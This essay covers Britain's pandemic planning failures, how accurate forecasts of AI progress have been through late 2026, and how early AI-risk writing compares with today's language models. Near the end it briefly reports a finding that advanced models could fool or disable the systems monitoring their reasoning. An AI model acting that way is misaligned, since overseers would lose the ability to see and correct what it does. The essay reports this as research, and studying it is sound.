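British officials had been rehearsing for outbreaks since 2003. Exercise Shipshape, held that June after the country's first SARS case, drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them through tracing and isolation, without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment.

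In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone and did not complete the briefing paper or the work on quarantine. The association that represents English local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

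Britain was not ready even for the flu pandemic it had planned for. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed a flu pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Its organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". In February 2017 ministers agreed that officials should look at a range of scenarios and at more radical ways to control a virus, but the officials left both out of their work plan. By June 2020, Britain had still not fully acted on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

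The exercises had the same gap as the scenarios. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, too late for anyone to practise stopping it. Alice covered stopping a virus, but only in an outbreak of 50 cases. Before 2020, no exercise in any of the UK's four nations included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

### Why Britain could not expand testing and tracing

Public Health England, the agency in charge of tracing, had built a system for small outbreaks. Its former chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the Inquiry that "large scale" had meant a few hundred cases. Its job was to develop a test and send it to laboratories, mostly in the National Health Service (NHS). In January 2017 the agency acknowledged that laboratories might run short of capacity in a pandemic, but thought it was unlikely to use private ones. The Department of Health had begun to study quarantine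 in East Asia, then suspended the work to free staff for other tasks. A programme for dangerous airborne diseases had given England eight specialist beds.

An epidemic can overwhelm such a system within days. In Exercise Alice, each confirmed case had 13 contacts. At that ratio, if cases double every three days, roughly as they did in Britain in March 2020, 50 cases with 650 contacts become 800 cases with 10,400 contacts in 12 days. No government can equip laboratories and train thousands of tracers that quickly, so it has to do most of that work beforehand.

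On 12 March 2020 the government gave up testing and tracing most people outside hospital, and on 23 March it ordered people to stay at home. Hallett found that the government had "virtually abandoned" the 2011 strategy on its first encounter with the pandemic. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was improvised, with no guidelines on when to use it and no clear idea of what it would achieve.

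In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett pointed out that the government had neither applied nor adapted the strategy, so we can't tell from Covid-19 how well it would have worked. The pandemic did show that ministers would not accept the number of deaths expected in their own plan. An exercise that made them confront that number at the start of an outbreak might have revealed this years earlier.

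### Was South Korea wise or lucky?

In May 2015 a traveller returning from the Middle East brought MERS to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government then changed the law to give contact tracers wider access to records such as phone locations and card payments, and to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It also added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing. South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020 and approved a commercial test on 4 February.

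By the end of 2020, before vaccines could have made much difference, South Korea had recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from Covid-19. Britain, with about 30% more people, had recorded more than 70,000. Tracing was one difference, but South Koreans also took up masks early, and their country has no open land border. Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, also combined early testing with quarantine and travel restrictions, and it limited the spread too. Two successes in one region suggest that these measures helped, but they can't show how much each contributed.

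Luck played a large part in which disease had frightened South Korea. Its government was reacting to a failure and had not predicted that the next pandemic would be a coronavirus. If the infected traveller had stayed abroad in 2015, South Korea might have entered 2020 with a system much like Britain's. If the next pandemic had been a fast-moving flu, South Korea's tracers would have had less time to work, and Britain's flu plans would have been more useful.

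South Korea was lucky to have had such a relevant scare, but luck doesn't explain everything. MERS was an imperfect guide to Covid-19, because it kills about a third of known patients and at first seemed to cause few infections without symptoms. Covid-19 is far less deadly and infects many people who never feel ill. South Korea's laboratories were still useful, because they could test for a new virus whether or not it behaved like MERS. Britain did not need an outbreak of its own to learn from South Korea's. Its officials had had the same evidence since 2003 and had discussed South Korea's methods at Exercise Alice.

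### What carried over to Covid-19

Some British preparations were useful against a virus they were not designed for.

| Preparation | Original purpose | Use against Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs | Flu | None, because they do not work on coronaviruses |
| Protective equipment | Flu | Partial. A senior official said that national stocks never ran out, but some workers lacked the right equipment. |
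| Draft emergency law | Flu | A starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
| Extra staff and knowledge of medicine supplies | Leaving the European Union without a deal | Two former ministers said that this made the government "match fit" |
| Research projects ready to start in an outbreak | Pandemics in general | A head start for some studies, but Britain had committed only about £3.8 million to them in 11 years |

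The drugs were the most specific to flu and the least useful. Staff, laws and supply chains could be used for other purposes. But Brexit planning had also taken staff away from pandemic work, so the ministers' claim about it is incomplete. Britain also had to create its best-known infection survey from scratch, although it could have designed one in advance for any virus.

Vaccine research carried over best. Scientists studying MERS had found that the spike protein, which a coronavirus uses to enter cells, easily changes shape. They had also found that two small alterations would hold it in the shape that produces the most useful antibodies. In 2020 researchers made the same alterations to the spike of the new virus and used the result in mRNA vaccines, which deliver genetic instructions for making a protein. A manufacturer can target a new virus by changing the instructions while keeping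 most of the production process. The University of Oxford instead used a harmless carrier virus, which its scientists had already tested in people as part of a MERS vaccine.

The first volunteer received an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2003–04, American government researchers took about 20 months to get from the SARS virus's sequence to a first injection. The gap of nearly 18 months is probably an upper limit on the time saved, because SARS had died out by then, which gave the researchers less reason to hurry, and because governments in 2020 were willing to pay for almost anything that might help. Even six months would have been very valuable, since Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, just before its deadliest winter wave.

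This research was useful without anyone having to predict the specific virus, but it helped that scientists had already studied the family it belonged to. If the virus had come from a little-studied family, they would have had the production method but not the spike design.

### Why institutions plan for one form

Recent memory is part of the explanation. Officials told Hancock that there was a 3% chance of a flu pandemic each year, because there had been three in the 20th century. This is a reasonable base rate for flu but no guide to other diseases. It is not even certain which past pandemics were flu, since the "Russian flu" of 1889–94 may have been a coronavirus. SARS had left little impression on Britain, where it killed nobody. Hallett thinks the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was more recent and much milder than expected, gave the government a false sense of security. American officials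 had made the opposite mistake in 1976, when the memory of 1918 led them to overestimate the danger of swine flu.

Once a government adopts an official scenario, other organisations rely on it. Hospitals, councils and devolved governments planned for the numbers they received, and the Scottish assessors simply replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, had warned that people might treat a reasonable worst case as a prediction.

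Agreement among advisers made the scenario harder to question. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy. Hallett blames "groupthink", but the advisers were right about flu, which Whitty still considered the biggest predictable threat in 2023. The mistake was to treat the most likely pandemic as the only one. Even if every adviser correctly agrees that the next pandemic has a 70% chance of being flu, a plan that works only for flu has a 30% chance of failing.

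The government also divided budgets and responsibilities by named threat. One NHS programme dealt with rare, dangerous infections, a separate government board dealt with pandemic flu, and nobody had the job of connecting them. Emma Reed, the health official in charge of emergency preparedness from 2018, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or tracing with her. The Treasury planned only for financial emergencies, so it had no plan for supporting people who had to stay at home. In 2019, leaving the European Union without a deal was the named threat with a deadline. As staff moved to that work, the board that was supposed to act on the lessons of Cygnus went a year without meeting.

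### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett made ten recommendations, several of which address these causes. Risk assessors should replace the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios and consider how to prevent each emergency. "Red teams" from outside the civil service should challenge official advice. The four governments should hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, then publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six. The Cabinet Office should take over preparation for emergencies that affect the whole country, and a new independent body, set up by law, should advise on it.

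Hallett accepts that exercises are expensive, distract ministers and may rehearse the wrong danger. More scenarios would also have strained Hammond's small team, unless the government hired more people or dropped other work. A modest option would be to add a few scenarios that differ in how a disease spreads and whether people can pass it on before they feel ill, since those differences determine which measures work against the disease.

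The UK government had already added broader disease scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022. It responded to Hallett's report in July 2024 by announcing a review of national resilience, and replied in full in January 2025. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that ministers agreed "broadly" with the proposals but did not commit to several of them, including the independent body. The government published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025 and held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, that autumn. In its response to the Inquiry's second report, it said it had also made significant changes to its crisis structures.

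Hallett considered the independent body her most important recommendation. Without it, ministers and officials will largely decide for themselves whether they have acted on the results of an exercise, as they did after Cygnus.

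## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Early forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2012 researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it in 15 to 25 years, whatever year they were writing in. The experts' predictions were similar to everyone else's.

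This history gave careful forecasters good reason to doubt early dates. Since 2022, though, many of them have made the opposite mistake.

### Superforecasters and experts, 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity, tried to persuade each other, and answered shorter-term questions about technologies such as AI and renewable energy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

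One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for gifted school pupils. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts score about 1.91 and 1.67 under the squared-error rule from the earlier tournaments, where the worst possible score is 2 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

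Both groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks, which are standard tests that let researchers compare systems.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
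| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four mistakes are related because all the results depended on language models improving quickly. A forecaster who didn't expect that would have been wrong about all of them.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The real figure was about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Because the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts, they were more accurate on these questions but less accurate on AI, which may be why the two groups had nearly identical accuracy overall.

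Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The questions suited these rules, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, the study could have missed a weak link, but for now the accuracy of people's forecasts for 2025 can't be used to settle disputes about risks by 2100.

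### Enthusiasts looking one year ahead

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses with the survey's organisers. These forecasters were not typical of AI experts. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

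| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
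| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend, while others thought companies would withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI. They expected about half the revenue that the three companies were earning by the end of 2025, and more than three times as much public concern as pollsters found. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure. Many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from its actual rate of about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024.

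They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so that result is weak evidence about their skill. But their reasons were partly wrong, because many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expert training.

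People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected them later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still predict a late date, because they think the benchmarks leave out much of what a job requires. Another year of high scores would do little to change that person's mind.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a much bolder forecast. Its scenario describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year. It includes figures for revenue, computing power and benchmark scores, so readers can check it against events as they happen.

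The year 2027 was the team's most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write the scenario, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that view, there was only about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster than the scenario, so a well-calibrated team would have expected them to move more slowly.

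It did fall behind at first. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, developments that take 12 months in the story would take about 18 months in reality. The project, which is the group behind the scenario, found large differences between measures:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
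- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- The leading company's value reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- The best American companies were at most about two months apart, while the scenario gave the leader an advantage of three to nine months.

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They were grading their own predictions, as Kurzweil did. Favouritism is less of a worry in their case, because they gave themselves a mediocre mark and chose the lowest of these three figures.

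They repeated the exercise in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, with a central estimate of 75%. This estimate is not directly comparable with February's because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which progress had been slow.

Their largest error was expecting far more Americans to name AI as an important problem, a mistake the AI Digest's readers also made. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also counted the scenario's account of mid-2026 as more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government has already merged the country's leading AI projects and made computing power a high priority, and the team saw no sign of this. But their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones seemed roughly right.

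### How the expected dates moved

Forecasts of when AI will match or replace human experts are harder to grade because none of the dates has arrived, but we can see how the forecasts have changed and why.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a method called "biological anchors" to estimate when transformative AI would become affordable. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with living things. Her lowest estimate was based on what one human brain computes while growing up, and her highest on what all animals' nervous systems have computed over the course of evolution, which is about 10¹⁷ times as much. To estimate when someone could afford enough computation, she then forecast how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount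 they needed. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander credited Cotra with seeing that larger training runs would drive rapid progress. He thought her date was too late mainly because algorithms had improved faster than she assumed. Cotra had expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but later research suggested that they halved it about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16, compared with about 33,000 for halving every eight months. One wrong input could therefore move the date by many years even if the rest of the method was sound. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, so she is a skilled forecaster over one year.

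Forecast dates moved later again during 2025. Some researchers had expected a sudden leap that year. Greenblatt had thought that by August models might complete half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but there were no very large jumps. A randomised trial also found that experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project reported that it had moved its own forecasts later over the year.

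In 2026 they shortened. The best record is for Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and usually expects the earliest dates of its forecasters.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Start of very rapid, AI-driven progress | Median 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
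| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

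One of the methods behind the August forecast starts with u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that u − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that u was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

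Nobody knew the value of u, the speed-up from AI, at the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Employees of the AI company Anthropic had reported an average speed-up of 4 times. The rate of doubling was also uncertain.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Automated coder arrives |
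|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

Much of the uncertainty about the date therefore came from uncertainty about what was already happening, which is why a single report from inside a company could change the forecasts so much.

### The revision of November 2026

In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing some of the research.

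Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They calculated that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

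They checked the new date by extending several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI could do. Most of these methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods depend on information from the same company, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

Davidson also took the METR report as strong evidence for earlier dates (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). If METR was right, AI's effect on the speed of research was already larger, and growing faster, than Davidson had realised. Tadepalli largely endorsed the findings at first, but came to think that people were reading too much into them (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026).

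One of Tadepalli's objections is that extra computing power could have contributed to the acceleration. Researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to train finished models, and METR had not ruled out that Anthropic had greatly increased its computing power for experiments. In one model of AI research, doubling the usual growth of that computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

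In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, which seems hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest models rather than go back to an older one. Tadepalli calculated that this implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

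This is a strong argument against taking the polls literally, but METR had treated them as very loose evidence. METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had improved faster, which would still need an explanation even if the polls were worthless. Tadepalli's argument about computing power is one possible explanation. Tadepalli also points out that the report concerns AI research, so it can't show that AI will soon master fields where data is harder to collect. People who expect the difficulty of collecting data to cause a long delay had little reason to change their minds.

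Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took a position in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz thought many people were making a correction they should have made months earlier, and some were now overcorrecting.

### The panel that expects AGI around 2050

A much broader group expects later dates. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

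The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' date assumes that most of the panel will agree at some point before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median falls at about 2057. This is an approximation, because it combines the median answers to two questions.

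The gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's is too large to be explained by different definitions. The project's standard for automating white-collar work is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more demanding than beating 90% of professionals. The panel's requirements for price, commercial release and general agreement could add a delay, but probably not two or three decades. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so some members may have changed their forecasts since.

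On one of the panel's short-range questions, AI passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts' before the survey closed. METR measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public predicted 3 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

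The median expert also expected the record to reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. Greenblatt gave a historical doubling time of around 210 days for a similar measure that uses a 50% success rate. If the 80% measure grows equally fast, the record would reach eight hours in early 2027. Mythos was unusually good for its date, so the next doubling might take longer, but it would have to take several times longer for the 2030 forecast to be correct. The superforecasters' median of 2028 looks more plausible.

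The panel's members have come to expect faster change. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. They still expect less change than the leaders of AI companies do, but those leaders have a mixed record. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's summary of the first surveys, quotes Elon Musk's view in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that deadline is still a year away.

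The average expert on the panel expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that "rapid" progress, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and developing new cures for cancer, was the description closest to reality. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and the mistaken claim was widely repeated. Readers noticed the error, which the blogger titotal analysed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute corrected its report.

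The two statements can differ greatly. One expert may be sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another may see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks the panel might agree that progress was rapid.

### The million-dollar problems

The panel's forecasts about mathematics are a clearer test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving it. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

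The first solution came within a year of the survey's close. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, using computing and electricity worth at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous of the seven problems.

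The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that five expert mathematicians would judge whether AI had substantially assisted. Only a very strict panel would reject both results.

An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, so the result alone doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. But their numbers look odd next to the base rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which gives about an 8% chance of another solution within two years, 18% within five and 46% within fifteen. The panel's first two figures are close to the first two of these, so the median expert in effect expected AI to add very little to the usual pace of mathematics before 2030.

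The experts' reasons help explain this. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and thought that a Millennium problem would need deep new concepts or a new kind of AI. Some also noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, although the question was about a solution, not a prize. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's rival, that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Many others ignored this statement or dismissed it as a corporate claim. It was about two months too early for Navier–Stokes, and wrong about which company would solve it first.

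The panel was not unusually pessimistic. By mid-2026, seventeen people had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Their median forecast was December 2035, although that question required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

### Test scores and real-world effects

The most successful AI forecasts have been one-year forecasts of measured ability, where forecasters can extend a trend as they do with prices. The accuracy of forecasts of measured ability still depends on how far ahead they look and who makes them. Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated several scores three years ahead. The AI Digest's readers may have done better partly because they already expected fast progress, and progress in 2025 happened to be fast.

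Solving a prize problem is a breakthrough, like the nuclear chain reaction, with no such trend behind it. Rising scores should still have made a solution seem more likely, but forecasters had no way to convert progress on one kind of problem into a probability of solving a much harder kind.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Better data would improve some of these forecasts, but it may help less with public opinion, which can stay flat for years and then change after a single event.

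AI systems could improve on all of these forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that advantage shrinks on less traditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy.

### Do the new dates show learning or noise?

Good forecasters revise their forecasts when they get new evidence. But nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have taken any foreseeable change into account.

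In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. It may have been reacting too slowly each time, as Mowshowitz suspects many people do. But three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. In 2025 the project had moved its dates later, which also counts against a constant bias.

The team's revisions show some signs of learning. It publishes its ranges and the reasons for each change. In February 2026 it announced that it would watch for studies of how much AI was speeding up AI research, and METR's report in November provided that kind of evidence. The team admitted that the result was unexpected under its model and looked for the reason.

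The size of the November change is harder to defend. In August, Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave an even chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030. Three months later, Lifland thought a more difficult milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would likely arrive in 2027. How much one report should change a forecast depends on how much the forecaster trusted the old model. Suppose the model was right to give a 4% chance of an acceleration that large, and METR had an 80% chance of reporting one if it was real and a 10% chance of reporting one by mistake if it wasn't. In 1,000 such cases, METR would report 32 real accelerations and 96 false ones, so the chance that this one was real would be 25%.

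The team instead concluded that its model had probably been wrong, which was reasonable because the model was new and had little record of success. But a forecaster who distrusts a model that much in November should not have relied much on its dates in August. The forecast probably moved in that direction because of what the team had learned, though some of the size of the change was probably noise.

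A steadier forecast isn't necessarily a better one. The panel's median could stay at 2050 for years because most members don't follow each new result, and AI has already reached or nearly reached several nearer-term milestones earlier than the panel forecast. Those misses make it hard to treat the panel as the safe choice, though they don't prove that 2050 is too late, for the same reason that short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament revealed nothing about 2100.

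The next large set of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.

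## Has AI arrived in the form that people prepared for?

Early writers on the dangers of AI foresaw some of the ways today's systems misbehave, but they were mostly wrong about how people would build AI and who would have it. They pictured one self-improving program, available only to its designers. Instead, the first systems with broad abilities were language models, which rival companies trained on vast amounts of text and sold to the public.

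### What early writers expected

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out a nearly book-length design for AI that would help people and not harm them. He worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2012 two colleagues, Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who later studied old forecasts, made the case to academics in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought similar ideas to a much wider audience.

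| | Early expectation | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How people build it | A "seed" program designed to improve itself | Large neural networks that companies train on text and then on tasks |
| How it gets its goals | From a goal system that its designers build on purpose | From examples, ratings and scores during training |
| How suddenly it improves | In weeks or hours, once it can improve itself | Over several years so far, through a series of new models |
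| Who has it | Whoever builds the first one | Several rival companies, their many users, and anyone who downloads an open model |

A company first trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. From this the network learns facts, languages and a good idea of what people approve of. The company then adjusts it with examples and ratings of its answers. To make an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer, the company also trains the network on problems that software can score. Nobody writes a formula for the system to maximise. The closest thing to a written goal is a document like the "constitution" in which Anthropic describes, in ordinary English, the character it wants its models to have.

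Yudkowsky thought a single seed AI with an ultrarapid takeoff was both the most likely scenario and the right one to plan for. An AI that ran a city's traffic could harm a few million people, while one with advanced nanotechnology could harm billions, or about a thousand times as many. On a strict calculation, a 0.1% chance of the second therefore deserves as much weight as certainty of the first. He compared planning for the ultrarapid takeoff to building a bridge strong enough for tanks, which a minivan can also cross.

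Preparing for a severe danger also prepares people for a milder one only if the milder danger is a smaller version of the severe one. Language models are not weak versions of a seed AI, and they bring problems of their own, such as how strangers will use them. Similarly, Britain's pandemic planners prepared for a flu deadlier than Covid-19, and their plans left them unready for Covid-19.

Yudkowsky also listed assumptions that would make the problem easier or harder, and some from each list have come true. Today's models are neural networks that cannot read or freely rewrite their own goals, which he counted among the easier cases. But there are many different AIs instead of one, which he counted as harder. He advised designers to assume that an AI could hide its thoughts, which has been only partly true so far. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that the most advanced models reasoned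 through hard tasks in ordinary language, which people and other programs can monitor. It also found that real monitoring systems varied in quality and that models could fool or disable them.

The question of suddenness is still open. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O/R

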